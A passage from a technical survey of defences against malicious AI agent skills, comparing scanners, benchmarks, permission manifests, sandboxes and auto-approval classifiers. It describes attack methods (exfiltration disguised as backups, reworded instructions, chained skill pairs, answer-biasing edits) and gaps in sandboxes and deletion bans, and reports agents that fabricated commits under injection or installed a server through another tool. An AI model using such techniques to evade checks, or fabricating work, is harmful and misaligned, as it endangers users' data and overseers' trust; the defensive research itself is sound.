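SkillSieve's third stage is a jury of three models from different companies: GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They vote independently, and if they disagree, they review each other's evidence and vote again. If at least two vote malicious, SkillSieve classifies the skill as malicious. If only one still does after the second vote, SkillSieve blocks the skill and sends it to a person for review.

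Hou and Yang tested the system on the same 390 skills, of which 55 were malicious. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

| After this stage | Malicious skills flagged (of 55) | Harmless skills flagged (of 335) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 55 | 106 | 34% |
| Four questions | 55 | 28 | 66% |
| Jury | 52 | 5 | 91% |

The jury removed 23 false alarms but also cleared three malicious skills. It agreed at once on 76 of the 83 skills it reviewed, and four went to a person. One of those four was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have cleared it.

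The first stage processed 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes on a $440 computer and passed 86% of them as safe. The later stages cost about $0.04 for each skill that reaches them, so the average across all skills is about $0.006 (0.14 × $0.04). The average would nearly double for the Feishu packages, because the rules flagged 27% of them.

The accuracy figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Hou and Yang chose the 0.3 threshold after seeing that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in the benchmark scored 0.35, so the first stage was bound to catch all 55. The malicious skills also come from relatively few authors. Hou and Yang trained a conventional classifier for an optional shortcut, and its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.918, but only 0.671 on skills by authors missing from its training data.

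SkillSieve also caught all 100 skills that the researchers had disguised with five evasion techniques. But some of its rules target those techniques, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect skills disguised in unfamiliar ways.

### Observing a test run

SkillSieve never runs the package. But a test run in an isolated container can show which files a skill opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts, even if the code disguises these actions. Liu, Chen and colleagues used such runs in their search for malicious skills in public registries.

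*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses test runs to verify the labels in a benchmark for detectors. A language model inserted known kinds of attack into legitimate skills and listed the evidence each attack should leave, such as a web address, a file path or a command.

The coding agent OpenCode then loaded the skill in a container and received a request that matched the skill's harmless purpose. Monitoring software recorded network, file and program activity. The researchers accepted the label if the record contained a listed item, or if a second model judged with at least 70% confidence that the expected behaviour had occurred. Otherwise the first model received feedback and could revise the skill up to three times.

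This process verified 94.5% of the code-based attacks, 91.9% of those that combined code with instructions, and 75.8% of those that relied on instructions alone.

The labels for instruction-based attacks are less certain because many of these attacks leave no trace in the system record, so their labels depend on the second model's judgment. A run also counted if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so the label means that the skill contains an attack, but not necessarily that the attack worked. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label.

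The full benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills. Of these, 3,214 went through this process, 703 are real malicious skills that the researchers confirmed by hand, and 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners. For comparison, it includes 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which the researchers assumed to be harmless because they had passed the registry's screening.

Harmful behavior during a test run is strong evidence that an unknown skill is malicious, but a clean run is only weak evidence that it is safe. Each MalSkillBench run lasted at most six minutes and used one request, so an attack that waits for a certain date, file or request could easily stay inactive.

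### How detectors score on code and instructions

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners made for skills, some of them in two modes. The table shows the four configurations with published recall for each kind of attack.

| Detector | Recall, code (%) | Recall, instructions (%) | Recall, both combined (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 23.4 |
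| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5 | 83.1 | 98.9 | 36.6 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2 | 74.8 | 99.1 | 15.5 |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9 | 18.7 | 72.0 | 9.6 |

All four did worst on instruction-based attacks. The gap was widest for attacks that make an agent put biased or false content in its answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these, and Cisco's model-based mode caught 32.1%. Such an attack may contain no suspicious command, and harmless skills also tell agents what to write.

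Sentry, the strongest detector, caught 97.6% of instruction-based attacks, although the paper's abstract describes it as collapsing on them. Its weakness is that it also flagged almost a quarter of ClawHub's most popular skills.

A detector's ranking also depends heavily on the test set. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones. Most of the real ones direct the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite that contains malware, which antivirus services are built to recognise. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that deliver malware this way but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials. VirusTotal may therefore be quite useful against current campaigns but nearly useless against an attacker who writes instructions for the theft into SKILL.md.

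Tools made for other purposes did poorly. GuardDog, which looks for malicious software packages, caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, caught all of them but also flagged all 4,000 harmless skills, because it looks for instructions and skills consist of instructions. Combining the two kinds of tool didn't help much, since requiring both to agree missed most attacks and accepting a warning from either flagged most harmless skills.

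### Rewording a malicious skill

An attacker can keep the harmful step and change its wording, for instance by calling the transfer of files to an outside server a backup, an archive or a handoff. Lv and colleagues measured whether a detector's label survives such changes. They paired risky packages with reworded versions and calculated

consistency = pairs with the same label ÷ all pairs

A detector that labelled every package suspicious would score 100%, so a high score doesn't mean that the labels are right. In one batch of tests, Qwen2.5-14B flagged every risky package but labelled all the malicious ones as only suspicious.

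The researchers' own system, SkillGuard-Robust, is separate from the SkillGuard permission system described earlier. It first collects evidence of each kind of risk from every file, giving more weight to some types of file than others. It combines the evidence with the formula

s = 1 − (1 − a₁e₁)(1 − a₂e₂)…

where e is the strength of the evidence in a file and a is that file's weight. If two files have weighted evidence of 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Two weak hints in different files can therefore add up to a strong one.

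If the result is unclear, a language model looks for three patterns: hidden instructions that override others, disguised data transfers, and helper programs fetched from outside. Fixed rules then determine which pattern matters most. They classify a package with a hidden override as malicious and one with only a fetched helper as suspicious.

The last step compares a package with its reworded versions. If the system labeled the original suspicious but confidently labeled all the reworded versions malicious, it changes the original's label to malicious. The table shows results for 404 packages, which come from batches held back for testing and two larger sets based on public skill collections.

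| | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | SkillGuard-Robust, without the last step (%) | SkillGuard-Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages labelled malicious | 55.7 | 95.7 | 98.3 |
| Same label after rewording | 90.0 | 96.7 | 98.9 |

The middle column, which excludes the last step, better reflects practice. The last step raises the consistency score by making the labels match across reworded versions of a skill, but a registry that receives a new skill has no such versions to compare. Even without this step, the improvement over Qwen is large.

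Lv and colleagues also acknowledge that they developed the method alongside parts of the benchmark and that many of the attacks are reconstructions. The method did worse on a stricter test with packages from outside sources. They have not tested the method against attackers who adapt their wording to it.

### Scanners on AgentTrap, and the cost of false alarms

Zhuang and colleagues ran six scanners on the packages in their AgentTrap benchmark before any agent used them.

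| Scanner | Malicious packages flagged (of 91) | Harmless packages flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, rules only | 26 | 5 |
| Rules from Liu, Chen and colleagues | 31 | 7 |
| Rules and a language model, from Liu, Chen and colleagues | 44 | 3 |
| Rules and a language model, from Liu, Wang and colleagues | 50 | 4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

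VirusTotal scored zero partly because the researchers had, for safety, replaced real attack servers with inactive addresses and simulated services. This removed some of the evidence that an antivirus service relies on. The result still shows that VirusTotal misses attacks without known malware.

The judge's result of 80 out of 91 also needs caution because the same researchers built the test set. They based the judge's prompt on observed attacks on OpenClaw and their own analysis of plausible ones. Similar analysis shaped the attacks in the benchmark, so the prompt might fit those attacks better than it would fit another team's.

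Even with these results, most of the judge's alarms would be false in a large registry. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 1% are malicious. At the same rates, the judge would catch about 88 of the 100 malicious skills (80/91) and flag 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones (2/50). Of the 484 alarms, 396 (82%) would be false.

The table applies the same calculation to other detectors, using the rates from their own tests. Those tests used different skills, so the rows show how the rarity of attacks affects each detector's results, but they can't be used to rank the detectors.

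| Detector | Malicious skills caught (of 100) | Harmless skills flagged (of 9,900) | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues' judge | 88 | 396 | 82% |
| SkillSieve, all stages | 95 | 148 | 61% |
| Sentry, with a language model | 98 | 2,319 | 96% |
| VirusTotal, on MalSkillBench | 22 | 10 | 31% |

The judge's figure is very uncertain because it depends on two mistakes among 50 packages. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, which would make between 35% and 94% of the alarms false. Confirmed malicious skills were also well under 1% of the total in the large registry studies, and more of the alarms would be false if malicious skills were rarer.

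The judge would still be useful for deciding what to review. A person would have to examine only the 484 flagged skills instead of all 10,000, and 18% of them would be malicious instead of 1%. But automatically blocking every flagged skill would remove more than four harmless skills for each malicious one, and 12 malicious skills would get through.

### Content that changes after the review

A detector's verdict covers only the files it examined, not material that the skill fetches later. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reported that in June 2026 a security firm's harmless test skill passed every scanner the firm tried, even though the page the skill linked to could change after the scan.

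Changes to the package itself are easier to catch. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends using a fixed version of each skill, reviewing every update in full, and checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the files before deployment. The fingerprint covers only those files, so this check misses changes to pages they link to.

A reviewer can treat the link itself as a warning sign, and Anthropic's checklist rates network access as a high concern. Treating links this way would flag the June test skill, but also many legitimate ones, since Jia and colleagues found that 22% of skills depend on outside services.

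### Harm from several skills together

Two skills can each be correctly judged safe and still cause harm when an agent uses both. *Runaway Reaction* (October 2026) gives the example of one skill that loads passwords and API keys from a settings file and another that sends data to a web address, both of which are ordinary tasks. If the agent passes the first skill's output to the second, the second sends the user's passwords and keys off the machine.

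The paper explains this by counting the sequences of actions that become possible when skills are combined. The first skill can read keys and the second can send data, so an agent with both can read keys and then send them. Neither skill allows this sequence alone, so a detector that examines one skill at a time cannot find it.

The researchers searched 4,000 public skills for pairs with complementary abilities and selected 70 pairs for each of eight harmful outcomes. Three scanners passed about 98% of the individual skills. The researchers then ran unmodified pairs in OpenClaw with a request that described only a harmless task.

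| How the researchers chose the pairs | Runs with the harmful outcome (%) |
|---|---|
| Complementary abilities | 17.0 |
| Topic related to the harmful outcome | 7.1 |
| At random | 3.1 |

With prompts that helped the agent connect the two skills, the rate for complementary pairs was 27.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Editing the skills to work together raised the rates further, and most of the edited skills still passed the scanners.

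The 17% figure comes from pairs the researchers picked for their potential to do harm, so it doesn't estimate the risk for an ordinary user. The random pairs give a closer estimate, though few people install skills at random. The study also doesn't show that attackers have used this method.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a newer detection benchmark, cites related work on backdoors in skill-based agents (*SkillTrojan*) and on combining skills to evade scanners (*ColluSkill*).

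Checking combinations of skills is impractical for a registry but less so for a user. The 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues studied form about 2.3 billion pairs, whereas a user with 20 installed skills has only 190 pairs. Including groups of three or more would increase both numbers.

### What registries and vendors scan today

ClawHub checks each release with NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and its own ClawScan, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. ClawScan reviews the other two tools' findings and checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. The registry then publishes a risk level, which reflects how much power the skill has, and an audit status (such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious), which indicates how users should respond. A legitimate publishing tool can therefore be rated medium risk and carry a recommendation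 to review it. OpenClaw warns that an audit doesn't guarantee safety.

ClawHub notes that ClawScan does not run the skill, so it has the same blind spots as other methods that only read files. Another difficulty is that A.I.G currently can't inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects any skill that includes it.

The registry's methods have changed quickly. OpenClaw earlier described sending each new skill to VirusTotal, whose checks included a model-based analysis called Code Insight. A previous version of *Security Audits* treated VirusTotal's results as supporting information, but the current version no longer lists VirusTotal as part of the audit.

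Using several scanners makes sense because they find different things. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and SkillSpector on ClawHub and found that only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, only one of the three scanners raised a flag. This disagreement doesn't show which scanner was right, since SkillSpector reports risky behaviour in general and VirusTotal mainly looks for malware.

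According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the company scans skills only for customers on Enterprise plans. Scanning has been on by default for these customers since October 2026, unless they had already chosen a setting.

| Where someone uploads the skill | Automatic scan |
|---|---|
| Claude or Claude Cowork, Enterprise plan | Yes, if the setting is on |
| The same, with customer-managed encryption keys, zero data retention or a HIPAA (US health privacy) configuration | No |
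| Claude or Claude Cowork, other plans | No |
| Claude API | No |

Claude reviews each third-party skill when a member uploads or edits it, which usually takes less than two minutes. A skill that passes installs normally, one with a warning can still be used but shows a notice, and one that fails is unavailable unless an authorised person allows that version. The scan skips skills that were in the organisation before scanning was turned on, skills that users create with Claude, and skills that arrive through an MCP server. Anthropic says a pass does not guarantee that a skill is safe, and recommends also reviewing it manually, including running its scripts in a sandbox.

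Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises the restriction because companies on the cheaper Team plan can use the same add-on marketplace but must review the files themselves. The criticism is fair, since a ten-person company is less likely to have anyone who can review them.

Companies can also buy or run their own scanners. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a beta service that checks packages on upload, before they reach developers or agents. OpenClaw's scanning tool, documented on pkg.go.dev, can run SkillSpector and scanners from Snyk and Socket on a local skill. Its VirusTotal option looks up only single files and skips folders, so running it on a whole skill package gives no VirusTotal result.

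## Enforcing permissions while a skill runs

Permission enforcement can stop a harmful action even when nobody has recognised the skill as harmful, whereas a scanner protects the user only if it detects the malicious skill. SKILL.md may contain any instruction, and the model may try to follow it, but a mechanism outside the model allows or blocks each action.

Most mechanisms for enforcing permissions while a skill runs follow two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. Complete mediation means checking every access when it happens, instead of checking once at the start.

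Since skills don't have to declare what they need, an enforcement system has to get that information from somewhere else.

### SkillGuard's manifest

*SkillGuard* adds the missing declaration. Its designers took the idea from Android, where every app lists the permissions it may request. Each skill gets a manifest, a file that lists capabilities such as READ_FILE or POST_WEB (sending data to a website). SkillGuard then works in five steps:

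1. When a session starts, it loads a set of default permissions.
2. When the agent loads a skill, it adds the permissions in that skill's manifest.
3. Before each tool call, it translates the framework's name for the tool into one of its own capabilities. Frameworks name their tools differently, so this lets the same manifest work in several of them.
4. It looks for a permission that covers the capability and checks any constraints, such as a limit to files in the project folder.
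5. If a permission covers the call, the call goes ahead. If the capability is undeclared, a constraint fails or the permission counts as dangerous, the user decides. The user can allow the action once, allow it for the session under the same constraints, or refuse it.

The paper is inconsistent about undeclared capabilities. In one passage the user decides how to handle them, but in another SkillGuard blocks them outright, as it did in the experiments.

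Shell commands need an extra step, because a single command can start a script that reads files, installs software and contacts a server. SkillGuard has a small agent read the command and any project scripts it refers to, then list the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks that list against the permissions and blocks the command if the analysis fails. The permission rules are fixed, but a language model produces the list, so a script that disguises what it does might get past this step.

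Suppose the manifest of a skill for editing Word documents contains this entry, in simplified form:

```
capability:   READ_FILE
effect:       allow
constraints:  workspace_only = true
```

The effect could also be "confirm", which always asks the user, or "deny". The manifest also lets the skill run scripts, but it has no entry for POST_WEB. With declared requests approved automatically, as in the experiments, three calls would turn out like this:

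| Call | What SkillGuard finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read report.docx in the project folder | READ_FILE is declared and the constraint holds | Allowed |
| Read a tax return in another folder | READ_FILE is declared, but the file is outside the project | Not covered by the entry, so refused unless the user approves it |
| Run file_backup.py | The script posts the document to a server, which needs POST_WEB | Blocked |

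The third call is the backup attack from Skill-Inject. The model may treat the backup as a normal step, but SkillGuard blocks the call because the manifest doesn't include the capability it needs.

### What the evaluation found

The researchers first tested whether SkillGuard's list of resource types covers the resources that real skills act on. They took 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, 20 from each of its 63 categories, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random. Two researchers marked every explicit instruction to act on a resource, without consulting the list. They found such instructions in 784 skills, with 1,408 resources in total, and all but one (99.93%) fitted a type on the list.

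The vocabulary is therefore broad enough, but this doesn't show that skill authors would write accurate manifests. A faithful implementation could also interrupt people constantly, because 53% of the permissions that the researchers rated by risk were in the "dangerous" category, which prompts the user by design.

The attack tests used 50 Skill-Inject cases in each of three frameworks. The last column gives the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed while a contextual injection was present.

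| Framework and model | Contextual attacks: without → with SkillGuard (%) | Obvious attacks: without → with (%) | User's task completed: without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0 → 54.0 | 56.0 → 36.0 | 92.9 → 92.9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0 → 6.0 | 48.0 → 14.0 | 97.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 70.7 → 70.7 |
| All | 35.3 → 20.7 | 36.7 → 18.0 | 87.1 → 80.6 |

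SkillGuard stopped about four in ten of the contextual attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and half of the obvious ones. The benefit was clear in Codex and Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, it stopped only one attack of each type, since Haiku rarely carried out the injections even without SkillGuard.

The whole loss in completed tasks came from Codex, which finished 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. The researchers suggest that SkillGuard blocked legitimate steps whose capabilities were missing from the manifests. All these runs contained an attack, so they don't measure how often SkillGuard would interfere with an untampered skill.

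SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average, but its effect on running time varied. Claude Code's time fell from 338 to 193 seconds per run because it tended to stop after a refusal. Codex tended to make a new plan instead, and its time rose from 190 to 365 seconds.

The researchers call their results a lower bound on the protection because they approved every declared request automatically, and a real user might refuse some. This holds only for attacks that change a skill's instructions or scripts but not its manifest, since the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from the clean versions of the skills. Someone who publishes a skill that is malicious from the start would also write its manifest, and could declare POST_WEB for "backups". SkillGuard would then depend on the user to notice and refuse the request.

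A stricter design has a similar weakness. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox in which a skill starts with no access and can reach only the resources its manifest declares. Software checks the manifest against the skill's behaviour before installation. This check should catch a manifest that omits a resource the skill uses, but not one that declares too much access.

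Most attacks that got through SkillGuard used permissions the skill already had. In one, the skill had the agent forward every email in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding mail needs the same capabilities as sending it, and an email skill has to declare those. In another, the skill had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document. The agent read and wrote the same file as it would for any edit, so only the content was harmful.

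### Does it control influence on the context?

The SkillGuard paper divides a skill's power into two planes and describes SkillGuard as governing both. The context plane covers the instructions, examples and documents that a skill adds to the context, which shape the model's reasoning. The action plane covers effects such as changing files, using the network or starting other agents.

SkillGuard can control the agent's actions, but its control over context is much narrower. It treats loading outside content as a capability, so it can block a skill from bringing in another document. Once SKILL.md is in the context, though, nothing limits how the text changes the agent's plan, because SkillGuard intervenes only when the agent calls a tool. A skill that biases the agent's advice in a chat reply may need no further tool call, so SkillGuard would have nothing to check.

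The evaluation gives little evidence on this point either. Context accounted for only 2 of the 1,408 resources in the real skills, and no experiment tested the context controls separately. The word-replacement attack succeeded solely by leading the agent to write different text.

The researchers describe a case in which the agent's plan improved with SkillGuard. The user had asked for a summary of recent commits in a folder that had no Git repository. Without SkillGuard, the agent followed the injected instructions, created a repository and invented seven commits, which took 1,184 seconds. With SkillGuard, it reported that the task was impossible and finished in 80 seconds. The researchers credit the permission boundary, but agents vary from run to run, so one pair of runs can't establish the cause.

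### Sandboxes and approvals in Claude Code and Codex

Users of Claude Code and Codex set limits on the agent as a whole, without needing a manifest for each skill. Approval rules determine whether an action may start, and a sandbox limits what a running program can reach. The sandbox matters most for bundled scripts, which need no further approval once they start.

The table summarises the usual settings on a user's own computer, based on Anthropic's sandbox documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

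| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access from the sandbox | No domains allowed at first; each new one needs approval | Off; a command that needs it requires approval |
| Protected inside the project | Agent settings, skills, hooks and some Git files | The .git, .agents and .codex folders |
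| Not covered by the sandbox | The agent's own file tools, MCP servers and hooks | MCP servers and app connectors, which have separate controls |

Suppose a presentation skill runs the malicious backup script in Claude Code with the sandbox on. The script can read the slides and, by default, the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials, since the sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. But it can't send any of this data to the attacker's server until a person or an automated process approves that domain. It also can't install a new skill or add a hook to the project's settings.

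Users can block the credential files as well. On Linux, Claude Code can instead give a script a placeholder for the real credential. When the script contacts an approved server, a program outside the sandbox swaps in the real value, so the script can log in without ever holding the credential.

Several settings weaken the sandbox's protection. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user normally sees a prompt before the retry, but an existing rule that allows all commands starting with curl also approves retrying them outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to exit instead. Native Windows has no sandbox. Companies can close most of these gaps through centrally managed settings.

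OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets Codex users set finer limits. A profile can make the project writable, hide every .env file in it (a common place for passwords) and allow connections only to listed domains. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes similar restrictions on the company's own staff, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

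Anthropic's engineering team calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. A skill that fetches data from an unusual website won't work until the user allows the site, and people who get tired of configuring the sandbox may turn it off.

### Who answers the approval requests

In Claude Code's old default, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, the user answers the permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, which uses a classifier.

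According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, then approves reads and most edits in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which by default blocks actions such as downloading and running code, sending sensitive data to outside servers or printing a live password. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

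Claude Code's requests to the classifier include the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not their results, so hostile text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, which a malicious script might alter.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites users' approval of 97% of permission prompts as one reason for the change. It also cites a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 89%. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

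These are the vendor's own figures, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than on their own computers. The gap is still too large to dismiss. In a separate test, the improved classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The article reports no separate result for malicious skills, whose harmful steps can look like part of the job.

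Auto mode also differs from a sandbox because it relies on a model's judgement. The classifier is separate from the agent but can still be wrong, whereas a sandbox rule applies in the same way however persuasive the skill is.

Codex has a similar option called Auto-review, but it reviews only requests that would need approval anyway, such as requests to leave the sandbox or use the network. Anything a script does within the sandbox goes ahead without review, so the sandbox's limits matter more. Codex can also treat approval requests for skill scripts as a separate category and reject them automatically.

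### Building the controls into the framework

A company may want to give every developer the same protections without setting up each computer by hand. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested whether ready-made controls could come with the agent framework, or harness. He added a sandbox called nono, a skill scanner and a ban on deleting files through the shell to Claude Code and Codex. He then packaged the same controls with Pi, a minimal open-source framework, as a version called SHarD that installs with one command.

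All the agents started with permission to do anything. Gore gave 1 point for each test passed and half a point for a mixed result, such as when an agent ignored a hostile instruction but repeated it. The table shows the percentage of available points earned before and after he added the controls.

| Control | Claude Code | Codex | Pi → SHarD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 58.3 → 100 | 50.0 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 100 |
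| Ban on deleting files | 50.0 → 100 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 50.0 → 100 |
| Skill scanner | 58.3 → 100 | 16.7 → 75.0 | 58.3 → 100 |

The perfect scores are limited evidence of security. The suite has 23 tests, and the published scores imply that six covered the sandbox and only two the deletion ban. Gore designed the tests to check whether a control works at all, not whether it can withstand a determined attacker. The results still support his narrower conclusion that the controls work as well in a packaged framework as when someone installs them by hand.

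The sandbox is harder to evade than the deletion ban. SHarD checks at startup whether it is running inside nono and, if not, restarts itself there. The operating system then enforces the limits on every program the agent starts, and nothing inside the sandbox can lift them. The deletion ban only compares the text of each shell command with patterns for rm and rmdir, so a Python script that deletes files by another method would get past it.

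In one test, Gore asked the basic version of Pi, running without restrictions, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, so the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A limit on which folders the agent could change would have prevented this.

Controls can also interfere with each other. Codex's own network proxy conflicted with nono's, so Gore couldn't filter Codex's connections by domain. Claude Code lost its connection until he allowed the domains of Datadog, a monitoring service, as well as Anthropic's. Each added domain is another place a malicious script might be able to send data.

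### Harm through permitted actions

Permission systems are weakest when the harmful action is one the task needs. SkillGuard proposes finer rules for network access, such as a list of the domains each skill may contact. This would stop a backup script from reaching an unknown server, but it wouldn't stop the email attack, because the forwarded messages go through the same email service as the user's own. A rule against that attack would have to restrict recipients, and the right recipient depends on what the user has asked for.

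Domain rules have the same limit in commercial products. OpenAI notes that these rules "do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy". Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can allow data to leak. Many developers need that site, but an attacker can have an account there too. Claude Code's proxy also doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish an ordinary upload from one containing a stolen file.

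*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making permission depend on the user's request. In one example, a skill for analysing code repositories collects information about the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. Both actions are legitimate if the user asks for a report with those details and wants it synchronised, but neither is if the user asks only for a local summary of risky commits. A manifest that allows these actions for the first request also allows them for the second.

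Wu and colleagues count a sensitive action as over-privileged if it meets either of two conditions:

- The user's request doesn't authorise it, considering the data it uses, where the data goes and what it changes.
- The task doesn't need it, meaning that without the action the agent still carries out the essential steps and achieves the user's goal.

SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose, and generates user requests to test them. It checks whether each request authorises the action and reruns the skill without the action. If it finds the action over-privileged, it rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it.

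The researchers found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills (9.6%). The count includes careless design as well as malice, so it isn't an estimate of how many skills are malicious. In their tests, the rewriting cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks.

This is a promising solution to the email problem, because forwarding the whole inbox is unnecessary when the user wants to send one message. But SkillScope makes its changes before the skill is used, based on requests it generated from the skill, and a real user may ask for something different. For steps written in SKILL.md, the new restriction also presumably works only if the model follows the rewritten text, and enforcement outside the model should remove that dependence.

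Other systems check more details of each action. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes one called VIGIL, whose rules can cover the order of actions, their arguments and where data flows. Such a rule could perhaps require an email's recipient to come from the user's request. The paper's own system, ClosureBound, instead checks that the skill and everything it depends on are still the versions for which someone granted permission.

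The word-replacement attack is harder to stop with any of these methods. The agent must write to the document to make the user's edit, and the same write can include the altered words. Blocking the write would break the task, and checking the file, program and destination wouldn't reveal the attack because all three are correct. Catching the change would require comparing the new text with what the user asked for.

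## How the three controls differ and what each misses

Retrieval-time control judges a skill against a request, malicious-skill detection judges a package, and permission enforcement judges an action.

| | Retrieval-time control | Malicious-skill detection | Permission enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this skill fit this request? | Is this package harmful? | May this action happen? |
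| When it acts | After the request, before the agent reads the instructions | Before publication or installation, and ideally at every update | At each action |
| Information it uses | The request and the skill's text | The package's files, sometimes a test run | A tool call, command, file access or network connection |
| Does the verdict depend on the request? | Yes | No | Usually not, though some systems set rules for each task |
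| Cost of letting the wrong thing through | The agent follows an unsuitable procedure | A malicious skill stays available for every later request | The harm happens, and may be irreversible |
| Cost of stopping the right thing | The agent works without the skill it needs | Users lose an honest author's skill, or someone has to review it | The task fails, or the user has to answer a prompt |

A better scanner can't replace good retrieval because the right skill depends on the request. A conflicting sibling can be the right skill for another request, but a registry has to give every user the same verdict. Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that such a verdict can't express "acceptable at a two-person startup, prohibited at a bank".

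A scanner also has to judge a skill before the agent has written many of the commands it will run. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following 39 skills, and only two appeared word for word in the skill's SKILL.md. Of the 144, 34.7% were of a type that none of the file's code blocks contained. These were all ordinary shell commands, so the improvisation wasn't dangerous in this sample, but a malicious skill might lead the agent to write dangerous commands.

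Each control can miss fewer attacks by raising more false alarms, or the reverse. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tested two scanners on 60 pairs of skills, each pair containing a malicious version and a harmless one. Cisco's scanner admitted 18.3% of the malicious skills and withheld 20.0% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's SkillSpector admitted only 1.7% of the malicious skills but withheld 53.3% of the harmless ones. Incomplete scans counted as withheld, which may have raised the withheld rates. Still, a registry that used SkillSpector this way could lose half its useful skills.

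### One request and four skills

Suppose a planner asks an agent for a map of her company's customer sites and a table of the distances between them. The addresses are in a spreadsheet in the project folder, and the skill library contains four mapping skills. The table below shows what each control would do if it worked as intended.

| Skill | Retrieval | Detection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
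| Suitable: makes the map and the table | Selects it | Passes it | Allows its actions |
| Conflicting sibling: computes the distances but returns only the map | Leaves it out | Passes it | Allows its actions |
| Malicious: makes both, then uploads the spreadsheet to its author's server | Selects it | Flags it | Blocks the upload, if the server isn't an approved destination |
| Overreaching: makes both, but first has the agent download and run an installer | Selects it | Probably passes it | Holds or blocks the installer |

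Only retrieval can stop the sibling skill, because the skill contains nothing a scanner would detect and does nothing the planner would block. If retrieval fails to stop it, no later control will correct the mistake, although the user will probably notice that the table is missing.

The malicious skill fits the request, so good retrieval makes the agent more likely to select it. Detection or enforcement may still stop it. The overreaching skill may come from an honest company and have a harmless installer, in which case the scanner should pass the skill. Whether an agent may run the installer unattended is up to the planner's employer. If the skill can't work without the installer, blocking it also makes the skill unusable.

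Suppose the malicious skill's author replaces the upload with a "road correction" that the agent applies, making one supplier's depot look closer than it is. The skill still fits the request. A scanner may well classify the correction as a normal calculation, and the detectors in MalSkillBench did particularly badly on attacks that bias an agent's answers. Enforcement wouldn't block this, because the agent only writes the table that the planner requested. The skill would then pass all three controls, and the planner would have to check the distances against another source to find the error.

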